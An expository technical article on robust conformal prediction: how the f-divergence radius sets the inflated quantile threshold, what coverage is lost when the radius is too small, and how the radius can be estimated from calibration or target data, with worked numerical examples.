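# Choosing and Estimating the Shift Radius in Robust Conformal Prediction

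## What the radius does in a robust prediction set

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching a margin of error to a model's predictions. It gives the user a set of answers instead of a single one, such as a price interval for a house or two or three candidate diagnoses for a scan. The set contains the true answer with a probability that the user picks in advance, say 90%. This holds for any model, even a poor one, as long as future cases come from the same population as the labelled examples used to set the margin.

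That condition often fails, for example when a hospital changes scanners or a model built on data from one city is used in another. Robust conformal prediction enlarges the prediction sets so that they keep their coverage for every new population within a stated distance of the old one. This distance is the radius, ρ. A radius of zero gives the ordinary method, and a very large one can give sets that contain every possible answer. For any ρ in between, a short calculation sets the threshold for including an answer, but it doesn't determine how large ρ needs to be for future data.

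### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, the usual form of the method, divides the labelled data into two parts. One part is used to train the model, and the other, the calibration data, is used to measure how wrong the trained model tends to be on cases it wasn't trained on. The error is measured by a score s(x,y), which is larger the worse the label y fits the model's prediction for the input x. For a regression model the score can be the absolute error, and for a classifier it can be the negative of the probability the model gives to y. The coverage guarantee holds for any choice of score, but Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call this choice the most important decision in practice because a poor score leads to needlessly large sets.

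Suppose there are n = 999 calibration points and the user wants 90% coverage, so α = 0.1. The user computes the 999 scores, sorts them from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉ as the threshold, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Here the position is 0.9 × 1000 = 900. The prediction set for a new input x holds every label y whose score is at or below the threshold. If the scores are absolute errors of a house-price model and the 900th is 40,000 euros, each prediction set extends 40,000 euros to either side of the model's estimate.

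Using the 900th smallest of the 999 old scores as the threshold gives at least 90% coverage if the old scores and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, with ties broken at random. It lands among the lowest 900 with probability 900/1000, and whenever it does, the true label is in the set. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. The argument assumes only exchangeability, so the coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. The guarantee holds on average over calibration samples and new cases, so coverage can be lower for some kinds of case and higher for others.

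The argument fails under a shift, when the calibration scores come from a distribution P0 and the new score comes from another distribution Ptest. If the model errs more in the target population, the new score lands in the top 100 more than a tenth of the time. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect on image classifiers, using new test sets that other researchers had assembled by closely following the original collection procedures. On the new version of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, standard prediction sets covered 88% of the true labels instead of the intended 95%. On the new version of ImageNet, they covered 80% instead of the intended 90%.

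A user who knew exactly how the population had changed could restore coverage without a radius. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that weighting the calibration scores restores 1−α coverage if each weight is proportional to the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data point is in the target population than in the source. But the user must know or estimate this ratio for every pair of input and label, which is feasible mainly when only the inputs or only the label frequencies change. Robust conformal prediction needs only a bound on how far the ratio is from 1 on average.

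### f-divergences and the ball around the calibration scores

An f-divergence condenses the likelihood ratio into one number. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0. For two distributions P and Q, apply f to the likelihood ratio dP/dQ and average the result over draws from Q:

D_f(P‖Q) = E_Q[ f(dP/dQ) ]

If P and Q are equal, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is 0. Because f is convex, the divergence is never negative. The function f(t) = t ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The chi-square divergence uses f(t) = (t−1)² in some papers and ½(t−1)² in others. The function f(t) = ½|t−1| gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event.

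The ball of radius ρ consists of all score distributions P with D_f(P‖P0) ≤ ρ, where P0 is the calibration distribution. The order matters because swapping P and P0 changes the value of the KL and chi-square divergences. Cauchois and colleagues (*Journal of the American Statistical Association*, 2024) set the robust threshold for the worst case, using the largest 1−α quantile of any distribution in the ball. The 1−α quantile of P is the score below which a share 1−α of its cases lies.

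### From the radius to the threshold

The ball contains infinitely many distributions, yet finding the worst one comes down to comparing two coins. Fix a threshold q and let β be the share of calibration scores at or below it, in the limit of endless data. Now imagine an opponent who wants to push coverage down to some z below β while keeping the divergence as small as possible. Coverage depends only on the total probability on each side of q. So the opponent does best to multiply all probabilities below q by the same factor z/β and all those above it by (1−z)/(1−β). Any unevenness within one side raises the average of the convex function f, by Jensen's inequality, without lowering coverage further. What is left is the divergence between two Bernoulli distributions (biased coins), one with success probability z and one with success probability β:

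β f(z/β) + (1−β) f((1−z)/(1−β))

Cauchois and colleagues define g(β) as the smallest z between 0 and 1 for which this expression is at most ρ. This is the lowest coverage that a threshold with coverage β on the source can have anywhere in the ball. To account for the radius, one sets the threshold at the quantile of the calibration scores at level g⁻¹(1−α), the inflated level, where g⁻¹(τ) is the largest β with g(β) ≤ τ. The inflated level depends only on f, ρ and α, not on the model, the score or the shape of P0, so a single binary search finds it for every application with the same three inputs.

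For f(t) = ½(t−1)² no search is necessary. Inserting f into the two-coin expression gives

½(z−β)²/β + ½(z−β)²/(1−β) = (z−β)² / (2β(1−β)) ≤ ρ,

hence g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1−β)), or 0 where this is negative.

With ρ = 0.01, a value that Cauchois and colleagues used in experiments on nine regression datasets, solving β − √(0.02β(1−β)) = 0.9 gives β ≈ 0.935. For the 999 scores from before, the empirical quantile at that level is the 934th smallest score. That threshold guarantees only 89.9% coverage in the worst case, for the same reason that the ordinary method uses n+1 in place of n. The finite-sample correction multiplies the inflated level by 1 + 1/n, which moves the threshold up to the 935th score and raises the guarantee to the full 90%. Protecting against a shift of 0.01 therefore moves the threshold 35 places above the ordinary one in the sorted list. If no shift occurs, the sets cover about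 93.5% of cases and are wider than they need to be.

The formal guarantee concerns the true shift ρ* = D_f(Ptest‖P0). Let the calibration scores be independent draws from P0, and let the new score be an independent draw from Ptest. If ρ ≥ ρ*, the uncorrected set has coverage of at least 1−α minus a term of order 1/n, and the corrected set has coverage of at least 1−α. The user need not know in which direction the population has moved, or whether the inputs changed or the way labels depend on them. The inequality ρ ≥ ρ* is all that the guarantee requires of the shift, and it is the part that nobody can read off the formula. (When ρ is below ρ*, the same theorem still gives a lower bound on coverage, which declines gradually as the gap widens.)

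A larger radius also requires more calibration data. With n points, the highest usable threshold is the largest score, so (n+1) times the inflated level must not exceed n. At α = 0.1, ordinary conformal prediction needs 9 points. Under the ½(t−1)² convention, ρ = 0.01 needs 15 and ρ = 1 needs 218. With fewer points, only the set of all labels has the guarantee. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), which applies robust conformal prediction to monitoring systems while they run, describes the same restriction on the sample size, the failure probability and the size of the shift.

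### A radius means nothing without its f

Suppose the target's 90% quantile equals the source's 95% quantile. Then the right threshold for 90% coverage on the target is the source's 95% quantile, and the radius has to be just large enough to raise the level from 0.90 to 0.95. Putting z = 0.90 and β = 0.95 into the two-coin expression gives that radius for each f. The fourth column of the table instead shows the inflated level at a fixed ρ = 0.01, and the last column gives the corrected threshold that follows from it.

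| Divergence | f(t) | Radius that raises the level from 0.90 to 0.95 | Inflated level at ρ = 0.01 | Threshold among 999 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t ln t | 0.021 | 0.937 | 938th |
| Chi-square, halved | ½(t−1)² | 0.026 | 0.935 | 935th |
| Chi-square, not halved | (t−1)² | 0.053 | 0.926 | 927th |
| Total variation | ½∣t−1∣ | 0.05 | 0.910 | 910th |

All four radii in the third column describe the same need. Conversely, the same radius, ρ = 0.01, is a demanding requirement under KL but a light one under total variation. The KL radius also depends on the base of the logarithm and the order of the two distributions. The 0.021 becomes 0.030 with the logarithm to base 2, and 0.017 with the distributions in the wrong order.

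The factor of two between the chi-square rows causes an inconsistency in the literature. Cauchois and colleagues introduce the chi-square divergence with ½(t−1)², but a page later they pair f(t) = (t−1)² with the closed form g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1−β)), which is correct only with the ½. Without the ½, the two-coin expression is (z−β)²/(β(1−β)), and the correct formula is β − √(ρβ(1−β)). Their synthetic experiments again name (t−1)² as the divergence, so someone reproducing a result at ρ = 0.01 has two candidate thresholds, the 935th score and the 927th.

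The slip is harmless in a paper but can do damage in use. If an analyst measures the shift in the table as 0.026 under the halved convention and enters that number into software that uses (t−1)², the software protects against only half the intended shift. It returns the 939th score instead of the required 950th, and coverage on the target can drop to about 88%. The opposite mistake, measuring 0.053 with (t−1)² and entering it into the printed formula, gives the 963rd score and sets that are wider than necessary. The same factor-of-two error can occur with total variation. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) defines it with ½|x−1| but states the condition α ≥ ρ/2, which fits |x−1|. With the ½ included, the condition is α ≥ ρ.

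The proofs of Cauchois and colleagues require f(t)/t to grow without limit as t grows. KL and chi-square satisfy this condition, so no distribution in the ball can put probability where P0 has none. Total variation does not. A shift of 0.1 in total variation can move a tenth of all cases to scores higher than any the source produces, so no finite threshold can guarantee more than 90% coverage. The arithmetic for total variation is simpler, though. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, give the closed form g(β) = max(0, β−ρ), so the inflated level is 1−α+ρ. Equivalently, an unadjusted threshold loses at most ρ of coverage under a total variation shift of ρ, which *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves for its own stopping rule.

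Some methods do not use f-divergences. The Lévy–Prokhorov ball, which Rahaman and colleagues also use, has two parameters: ε, the distance every score may move, and ρ, the share of cases whose scores may change by any amount. The threshold is the quantile at a level raised by about ρ, plus ε. Because ε is in the units of the score, it cannot be compared with any entry in the table.

### Shift in the data and shift in the scores

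The ball so far contains distributions of scores, but people usually think of shift as a change in the data, such as a different mix of patients or a different camera. The data-processing inequality connects the two: applying the same fixed function to data from two distributions cannot increase the f-divergence between them. Let Q0 be the source distribution of pairs (x,y) and Q the target distribution. If D_f(Q‖Q0) ≤ ρ, then the score distributions they induce satisfy D_f(Ptest‖P0) ≤ ρ, and the guarantee applies.

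This again follows from Jensen's inequality. Many data points share the same score, and the likelihood ratio at a given score is the average of the ratios of the data points that have it. Because f is convex, averaging the ratios before applying f gives a result no larger than applying f first and then averaging. The reduction to two coins uses the same step with a function that takes only two values, indicating whether the score is below q.

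*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification* depends on this kind of step. It assumes a bound on the f-divergence between distributions of a system's whole trajectories, and its algorithms then have to work out the resulting shift in functions of those trajectories.

A radius that bounds the divergence of the data is safe, but it can be far too cautious because the scores may shift much less than the data. Suppose half the calibration data come from clinic A and half from clinic B, while the target population comes entirely from clinic A. The likelihood ratio is 2 for A's patients and 0 for B's, so the divergence with f(t) = ½(t−1)² is 0.5. At α = 0.1, that radius gives an inflated level of 0.992 and a threshold at the 992nd of the 999 scores. But if the model errs equally often and equally badly in both clinics, the score distribution has not changed, so ρ* is zero and the 900th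 score is the right threshold.

Measuring the shift on the scores avoids that waste, but the score distribution depends on the model and on the choice of score. The same new population can therefore have a small ρ* for one model and a large one for another. An analyst who retrains the model has to establish the score-level radius again, whereas a bound on the shift in the data still holds.

### Where the number can come from

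In all of these results, ρ is an input. Ai and Ren fix it at the start of their construction, where it bounds only the change in how labels depend on inputs, and they correct for the change in the inputs by weighting. In the motion-planning work of Rahaman and colleagues, the radius has to cover the gap between synthetic trajectories from a generative model and real ones. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that its image experiments offered no obvious way to choose the radius of a chi-square ball, which left only empirical tuning. Choosing a generous value does not solve the problem. In tests on images with increasingly severe corruption, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found that any fixed allowance eventually became too small, while larger allowances made the sets larger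 from the start.

A user can choose ρ in several ways. The calibration data contain easier and harder subgroups, and Cauchois and colleagues offer procedures that choose a radius large enough to cover the harder ones. A small labelled sample from the target population gives direct evidence about its scores. Unlabelled target inputs are easier to obtain and reveal a change in the inputs, but as Ai and Ren stress, they do not identify a conditional shift. If the user has records from several past environments, such as earlier sites or periods, the distances among them can indicate how far away the next one may be. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets for* (2026) applies split conformal prediction to these distances, assuming that old and new environments are exchangeable. If no such data exist, the user assumes a value of ρ and repeats the calculation with a range of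 others to find the radius at which the conclusion no longer holds.

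## What a radius that is too small costs

When the radius ρ is smaller than the true shift ρ*, part of the guarantee remains. The main theorem of Cauchois and colleagues gives a lower bound on coverage for any combination of the two:

P(true label in the set) ≥ g_ρ*( ⌈n · g_ρ⁻¹(1−α)⌉ / (n+1) )

Here g_r(β) is the lowest coverage that a threshold with source coverage β can have within distance r. The radius ρ appears only inside the brackets, where it determines a position in the sorted list of n calibration scores. Dividing that position by n+1 gives the threshold's average coverage on the source. The outer function, whose radius is ρ*, converts this into the worst possible coverage on the target.

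The proof starts from the fact that target coverage at any threshold is at least g_ρ* applied to source coverage. Because g_ρ* is convex, the inequality still holds when both coverages are averaged over calibration samples. The rank argument from ordinary conformal prediction then gives a lower bound on average source coverage.

### How much coverage remains

Take α = 0.1 and the chi-square divergence with f(t) = ½(t−1)². A radius of 0.01 puts the threshold at the inflated level 0.935. If the true shift is 0.05, worst-case coverage is

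0.935 − √(2 × 0.05 × 0.935 × 0.065) ≈ 0.857.

If the true shift is 0.1, a radius of 0.01 gives worst-case coverage of 0.825. An uncorrected threshold gives 0.766, so even a radius ten times too small recovers almost half of the lost coverage.

These worst cases can occur. Suppose scores above the threshold are 2.7 times as common in the target as in the source, and every score below it is 12% less common. The target then has a chi-square divergence of 0.1 from the source, and coverage on the target is 0.825.

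Subtracting the two versions of g gives the loss directly. With β for the inflated level, coverage falls short of 1−α by at most

(√ρ* − √ρ) · √(2β(1−β)).

At ρ = 0.01 the second factor is 0.349, so a true shift of four times the radius lowers coverage by 3.5 percentage points, as much as the radius had added to the level. Because of the square root, even small shifts lower coverage noticeably. With no correction, a shift of 0.01 can lower coverage by as much as 4.2 points, and a shift of 0.1 by 13.4.

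When shift is measured in total variation, the worst-case coverage loss grows linearly with the shortfall in the radius. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* that a shift of size ρ* lowers the worst-case coverage at a given threshold to the source coverage minus ρ*. Since a radius of ρ raises the coverage level by ρ, the worst-case loss is exactly ρ* − ρ.

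The table gives worst-case coverage at α = 0.1 with plenty of calibration data. Its two halves cannot be compared row by row, because a shift of 0.05 means something different under each divergence.

| True shift ρ* | Chi-square, no correction | Chi-square, ρ = 0.01 | Chi-square, ρ = 0.05 | Total variation, no correction | Total variation, ρ = 0.01 | Total variation, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
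| 0 | 0.900 | 0.935 | 0.961 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.858 | 0.900 | 0.934 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 0.805 | 0.857 | 0.900 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.766 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 0.20 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.839 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

### The sufficient radius

The 1−α coverage guarantee no longer holds when ρ is below ρ*. Actual coverage may not fall, however, because the table assumes that the population shifted in the most harmful direction, and real populations seldom do.

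For one given target, the radius has to be just large enough to lift the threshold to the target's own 1−α quantile. Let β* be the share of source scores at or below that quantile. The inflated level g_ρ⁻¹(1−α) is the largest β whose two-coin divergence from 1−α is at most ρ. It therefore reaches β* once ρ equals

ρ_suff = β* f((1−α)/β*) + (1−β*) f(α/(1−β*)).

This is the sufficient radius. If β* is 1−α or less, the ordinary threshold already covers enough, so the sufficient radius is zero. Otherwise, the formula gives (β* − (1−α))² / (2β*(1−β*)) for the halved chi-square divergence and β* − (1−α) for total variation. Cauchois and colleagues apply the same idea to any threshold, calling a radius sufficient if the robust set contains the set defined by that threshold.

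The sufficient radius never exceeds ρ*. It is the divergence between two coins that record only whether a score lies at or below the target's quantile, one coin for the target and one for the source. By the data-processing inequality, reducing the scores to this yes-or-no record cannot increase their divergence. (For simplicity, this assumes continuous scores.)

The two can differ widely. Suppose a clinic stops seeing the easier half of its patients, those with scores below the median, and the rest stay the same. Then ρ* = 0.5, as in the earlier example of the two clinics. The target's 90% quantile is the source's 95% quantile, so a radius of only 0.026 is sufficient. With ρ = 0.01, the sets cover 87% of the new patients, although the theorem guarantees only 69%. If the clinic loses the harder half instead, ρ* is again 0.5, but the sufficient radius is zero and the ordinary sets cover every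 patient.

In a milder example, *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) raises the standard deviation of Gaussian noise in an aircraft simulation from 3 in the calibration data to 3.5 in the test data. If the score were the absolute value of one such noise term, ρ* would be 0.036 and the sufficient radius 0.019. A radius of 0.01 would give 88.6% coverage, compared with a guarantee of 86.9%, so the guarantee is close to the actual coverage when the noise grows evenly like this.

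### What good past coverage proves

If the sets from a radius of 0.03 covered 90% of cases in last year's target population, then 0.03 was at least about the sufficient radius for that population, but ρ* could still have been larger than 0.03.

The clinic that lost its easier patients fits this description. At ρ = 0.03 the sets cover 90.4% of its remaining patients, even though ρ* is 0.5. The same sets would cover 74% of another population at the same distance but shifted in the worst direction, so good coverage at the clinic doesn't guarantee it there. Cauchois and colleagues also saw coverage hold on several regression datasets whose measured divergence was larger than the radius.

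The same gap appears in research on distributionally robust optimization, which makes decisions that hold up under every distribution in a ball. The ball is often centred on the observed sample to allow for sampling error, and it is usually meant to contain the population that produced the sample. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) notes that a smaller ball can provide the statistical guarantee even if it has little or no chance of containing that population. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* makes the similar point that a correction taken from conformal prediction can reach the right quantile without being a valid radius for the whole distribution.

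In those settings, the data come from the population in question, so the analyst can use a theory of sampling error to determine how small the ball may be. Under a shift, the data come from a different population, and an analyst who picks a smaller radius is relying on an assumption about the direction of the shift.

Simulations in the same paper show that a radius tuned on one distribution can be too small for another. The simulations added r₁/√K to the empirical 90% quantile of K scores and tested which values of r₁ made the sum reach the true quantile in at least 95% of samples. For uniform scores r₁ = 1 was enough, but normal scores needed 4, the largest of the four values tested.

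### Why the failure is silent

The calibration data cannot reveal that ρ is too small. Held-out source cases come from P0, and a threshold at the level 0.935 covers about 93.5% of them whether ρ* is 0.01 or 10. A routine coverage check on these cases will even make the sets look too cautious. If the score is the absolute error, the intervals are as wide on the target as on the source, so their width doesn't reveal the problem either.

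*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) shows an extreme case with ordinary conformal prediction. Its five models for detecting chronic kidney disease had a coverage target of 90%. On held-out cases from the source dataset, four met the target, with coverage between 92% and 98%. On patients from a different hospital database, coverage was between 21% and 25% for all five.

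The two-coin formula gives a lower bound on the shift needed to produce such a drop. The random forest went from 96.7% to 20.6%. If we take these rates at face value, the halved chi-square divergence between the two score distributions is at least 0.761² / (2 × 0.967 × 0.033), or about 9. All the radii in the table are much smaller. A radius of 9 would also require about 1,800 calibration cases for any finite threshold to have the guarantee at α = 0.1.

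Only labelled cases from the target can expose the failure. For each one, the user records whether the set contained the true label and then tests whether the miss rate is above 10%. Suppose true coverage is 0.825. A one-sided test at the 5% level that should detect this with 80% probability needs roughly

[ (1.645 √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 √(0.825 × 0.175)) / 0.075 ]² ≈ 118

labels, so about 120. An exact binomial test needs a few more. Smaller failures take much longer to find: coverage of 0.857 requires about 335 labels, whereas 0.766 requires only about 40. With 30 labels, the exact test would notice coverage of 0.825 about one time in four. A user who checks 30 cases and finds nothing alarming has therefore learned little.

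In some applications, the labels arrive too late to help with the current case. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, the score compares a prediction with the monitored system's actual trajectory, so it is available only after the trajectory is complete.

### When no finite radius is large enough

The theorem applies only if ρ* is finite. If the target gives positive probability to a set of scores that has probability zero under the source, the likelihood ratio is infinite on that set, which makes the KL and chi-square divergences infinite too. Every finite radius is then smaller than ρ*, so the guarantee cannot apply. Ai and Ren exclude this case in their definition of an f-divergence by requiring the first distribution to be absolutely continuous with respect to the second. This means that any event with probability zero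 under the second distribution must also have probability zero under the first.

The effect on coverage depends on how much of the target's probability lies outside the source's range. Suppose 2% of target cases score higher than any source case can, and the scores of the other 98% follow the source distribution. The ordinary threshold still covers 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2%. A chi-square radius of 0.0023 would restore 90%, although ρ* is infinite. If 15% of target cases score that high, no threshold within the source's range covers more than 85%, so the sufficient radius is infinite too.

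Total variation remains finite in both cases, at 0.02 and 0.15. Aolaritei and colleagues list as an advantage of their shift model, which includes total variation, that it allows scores outside the source's range. But the threshold becomes infinite once the radius reaches α. The runtime-verification study used an estimated bound of 0.142 in one example, and at that radius a user who wanted 90% coverage (α = 0.1) would get the set of all labels.

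The chi-square divergence can be infinite even when both distributions have the same range. In the Gaussian noise example, it becomes infinite once the target's standard deviation reaches √2 times the source's, here 4.24, because the squared likelihood ratio then grows at least as fast as the source's tail shrinks. At a standard deviation of 4.5, the sufficient chi-square radius is 0.28, but no finite chi-square radius carries the guarantee. The KL divergence is 0.22, so a KL radius of that size is valid. The choice of f therefore determines which shifts the guarantee can cover.

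If the target data include patients with a disease that never occurs in the calibration data, the KL and chi-square divergences between the two data distributions are infinite. The divergences between the score distributions can still be finite if the model's scores for those patients fall within the range of the calibration scores.

### When the radius is an estimate

So far ρ has been a fixed number. If the user estimates it from data, the result ρ̂ is random and sometimes falls below ρ*. Suppose the estimation method ensures that ρ̂ ≥ ρ* with probability at least 1−δ, and that ρ̂ is independent of the calibration scores and the new case. Given any value of ρ̂, the calibration scores are then still independent draws from P0, and the theorem applies as if ρ̂ had been fixed in advance. With the finite-sample correction, coverage is at least 1−α whenever ρ̂ is large enough, so overall

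P(true label in the set) ≥ (1−δ)(1−α).

With α = δ = 0.05, the product (1 − α)(1 − δ) is 0.9025. A user who wants 90% overall can also choose δ = 0.01 and α = 0.09, which requires more confidence in the radius but lower coverage from the prediction set. *A Unified Perspective* proves the same product rule for a threshold that reaches its coverage target in all but a small share of calibration samples.

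The rule gives 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 because it counts coverage as zero whenever ρ̂ is too small, which is pessimistic. If coverage in those cases were still 80%, the total would be 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.9425. However, 0.9025 is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, and a user who gets a low ρ̂ keeps the same low threshold for every later case.

The simplest way to ensure independence is to split the data. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) estimates several quantities on one part and treats them as fixed when it computes confidence bounds on the other. It limits the chance that any bound fails to the sum of their individual failure probabilities. Ai and Ren likewise estimate the change in the inputs on one fold and calibrate the threshold on another. *Conformal-DRO* (2026), which builds sets of plausible distributions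 from conformal predictions, requires the user to make its tuning choice independently of the final calibration sample.

If the same scores determine both the radius and the threshold, their errors can reinforce each other. A calibration sample that happens to contain few high scores gives a low threshold at any level. It may also make the population look more uniform than it is, which leads to a small ρ̂ and an even lower threshold. The product rule no longer follows, because ρ̂ now depends on the scores.

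A slightly weaker bound still holds: coverage is at least 1−α−δ, or 0.90 in the example instead of 0.9025. The threshold never falls when the radius rises, so whenever ρ̂ ≥ ρ*, the prediction set contains the set that ρ* would have produced from the same scores. The set from ρ* misses the label with probability at most α, and ρ̂ falls below ρ* with probability at most δ, so the total probability of a miss is at most α+δ. This still requires a proof that ρ̂ is at least ρ* with probability 1−δ.

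Many data-driven radii have no such proof. Suppose an analyst has 50 labelled cases from a difficult site within the calibration data and picks the smallest radius whose threshold covers 45 of them, or 90%. The threshold is then the 45th smallest of the site's 50 scores, so the expected coverage for a new case from the same site is 45/51, or 88.2%.

One procedure from Cauchois and colleagues also reuses data in this way. It splits the sample, searches the first half for a harmful direction of shift, and uses the second half to set both the threshold and the radius. The theorem for a fixed ρ does not cover that last step, and they analyse the procedure with separate results that hold only approximately in finite samples.

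An analyst who chooses the radius from the same scores can still claim protection up to that radius by using a higher level. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error of the empirical distribution at all levels at once, so it holds even for a level chosen after looking at the data. For 95% confidence, the analyst adds √(ln 20 / (2n)) to the level. With 999 scores and a chosen radius of 0.01, this raises the threshold from the 935th score to about the 974th.

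## Estimating the radius from the calibration data alone

An analyst who has no data from the target population can still check how unevenly the model performs on the calibration data. Coverage may be 90% overall but 97% for some kinds of case and 75% for others. Cauchois and colleagues use this unevenness to choose ρ. They argue that variation within the present data suggests how much future data will vary, and that a future shift could be as large as the differences already in the sample.

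The motivating case is a population made up of several groups. If the threshold gives at least 90% coverage in each group, any future population that mixes the same groups in other proportions also has at least 90% coverage, because its coverage is a weighted average of the groups' coverages. The analyst therefore looks for a group with high scores and raises the threshold until the prediction sets contain 90% of that group's labels. Finally, the analyst converts this threshold into a divergence, which is the radius.

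### Worst coverage over subsets

Data rarely come with a list of the groups that matter, so the method searches half-spaces, slabs and balls in the input space. A half-space contains all inputs x with vᵀx ≥ a, where the direction v gives each input variable a weight and a is a cut-off. A slab contains the inputs with a ≤ vᵀx ≤ b, and a ball contains all inputs within some distance of a centre. For example, if v weights a patient's age and blood pressure equally, a half-space contains the patients for whom the sum of the two is high, and a slab contains those for whom it lies between two cut-offs.

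A very small region can have low coverage by chance, so the analyst sets a minimum mass δ, the smallest share of the population that a region may contain. The worst coverage of a prediction set C over a collection of regions R is then

WC(C) = inf { Q0(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ R) : Q0(X ∈ R) ≥ δ },

where Q0 is the source distribution of inputs and labels. Each region stands for a possible future in which only the inputs in R still occur. The labels depend on the inputs as before, so all these futures are covariate shifts. A later revision of the paper also allows regions of the form v(x) ≥ a with curved functions v. Using every possible function would protect against any covariate shift, but a practical search has to make do with a much smaller collection.

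Finding the worst half-space or slab over all directions means minimising a non-convex function of d variables, which is intractable when d is large. Searching along a single direction v is easy. The analyst sorts the cases by vᵀx, marks each one as a hit or a miss, and finds the run of at least δn consecutive cases with the highest share of misses. This is the maximum density segment problem, and the whole calculation takes about n·d steps.

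Suppose there are 30 calibration cases, with α = 0.1 and δ = 1/3. The empirical 90% quantile is the 27th smallest score, which leaves three misses. Suppose these are at positions 4, 22 and 27 when the cases are ordered by vᵀx. A slab must contain at least ten neighbouring cases, and the slab from position 18 to 27 contains two misses, so the worst coverage along v is 80%. If case 22 has the lowest score of the three, raising the threshold to that score, the 28th smallest, leaves only cases 4 and 27 as misses. They are far enough apart that every allowed slab has at least 90% coverage.

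### Algorithm 1: sampling directions

Since the worst direction is out of reach, Algorithm 1 asks for good coverage in most directions:

1. Draw k directions at random from a distribution that represents plausible shifts, such as the uniform distribution over all directions.
2. For each direction, find the smallest threshold at which the worst coverage along it is at least 1−α.
3. Sort the k thresholds and take the one at the quantile 1−α_v, where α_v is the share of directions that may remain unprotected. With k = 5,000 and α_v = 0.05, this is the 4,750th.
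4. Convert the threshold into a radius ρ̂.

Finally, the analyst finds the share β of calibration scores at or below the threshold and substitutes β and z = 1−α into the two-coin expression. In the example with 30 cases and a single direction, β is 28/30, and the halved chi-square divergence is 0.0333² / (2 × 0.933 × 0.067), or about 0.009.

The distribution of directions is an assumption about the future. An analyst who expects a particular change, for example over time or in a protected attribute such as age, can put more weight on directions that involve it. The uniform distribution weights all directions equally, and it becomes less useful as the number of input variables grows, as a later example shows.

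### A threshold rewritten as a radius

By Lemma 3.1 of Cauchois and colleagues, if no two calibration scores are equal, putting ρ̂ back into the robust method returns exactly the threshold that Algorithm 1 started from. The prediction sets are therefore the same whether or not the analyst computes a radius, and the choice of f affects only the description of which other shifts the sets can withstand.

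This ρ̂ can be far smaller than the divergence of the shift that motivated it. Suppose the future population consists of one third of the present one. The calculation used for the two clinics then gives a halved chi-square divergence of 1 for the data.

At α = 0.1, a radius of 1 inflates the level to 0.995 and puts the threshold at the 996th smallest of 999 scores. But if the third's own 90% score quantile lies at the overall 95% quantile, the right threshold is near the 950th score. The conversion then gives only the radius sufficient for that third, ρ̂ = 0.026, which is about a fortieth of the data-level divergence.

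The 996th score protects against every distribution within a chi-square distance of 1, most of which do not resemble a third of the data. The 950th score protects only the third that the search found. The 967th score lies between them, protects every possible third, and needs no search. If a third of the population contained all the misses, its miss rate would be three times the overall rate, so an overall miss rate of 0.1/3, or a level of 0.967, keeps the miss rate of any third at or below 0.1.

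The general version of this level is 1−αδ, which caps the radius the search can return. At α = 0.1, under the halved chi-square divergence, the cap is 0.026 for δ = 1/2, 0.069 for δ = 1/3 and 0.41 for δ = 1/10. Apart from rounding, these caps hold however badly the model performs on parts of the data. The analyst sets the cap by choosing δ, and the data determine where ρ̂ falls between zero and the cap. The problem of choosing ρ has partly become one of choosing δ, which at least has a plain meaning. It is the smallest fraction of today's population that might make up the whole of tomorrow's.

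### What Theorem 2 proves

The thresholds in Algorithm 1 come from a sample, so coverage in the population can be lower than in the data. Theorem 2 bounds the difference. The bound depends on V, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the collection of regions, which is the largest number of points that the regions can separate in every possible way. For half-spaces in d dimensions, V = d+1. The coverage error and the error in the minimum mass are

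c√((V log n + t)/(δn)) and c√((V log n + t)/n),

where c is a universal constant and t sets the confidence. With probability at least 1−e^(−t), the following holds for all but a share α_v + c√((1+t)/k) of directions: every region along the direction has coverage of at least 1−α minus the coverage error, provided its mass exceeds δ by the mass error.

A companion bound limits overcoverage. If the scores have a continuous distribution, then for at least about a fraction α_v of directions, the worst coverage exceeds 1−α by no more than the same kind of error. No method could do much better, because a threshold just high enough for 95% of directions is higher than necessary for most of them.

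The errors shrink roughly as 1/√n. The theorem does not give a value for c, so an analyst cannot use it to correct a threshold for a particular sample. With c = 1, half-spaces in ten dimensions, n = 5,000, δ = 1/3 and t = 3, which corresponds to 95% confidence, the coverage error in the bound is 0.24. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about five million calibration cases. The bound may be loose, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful level of coverage for samples of ordinary size.

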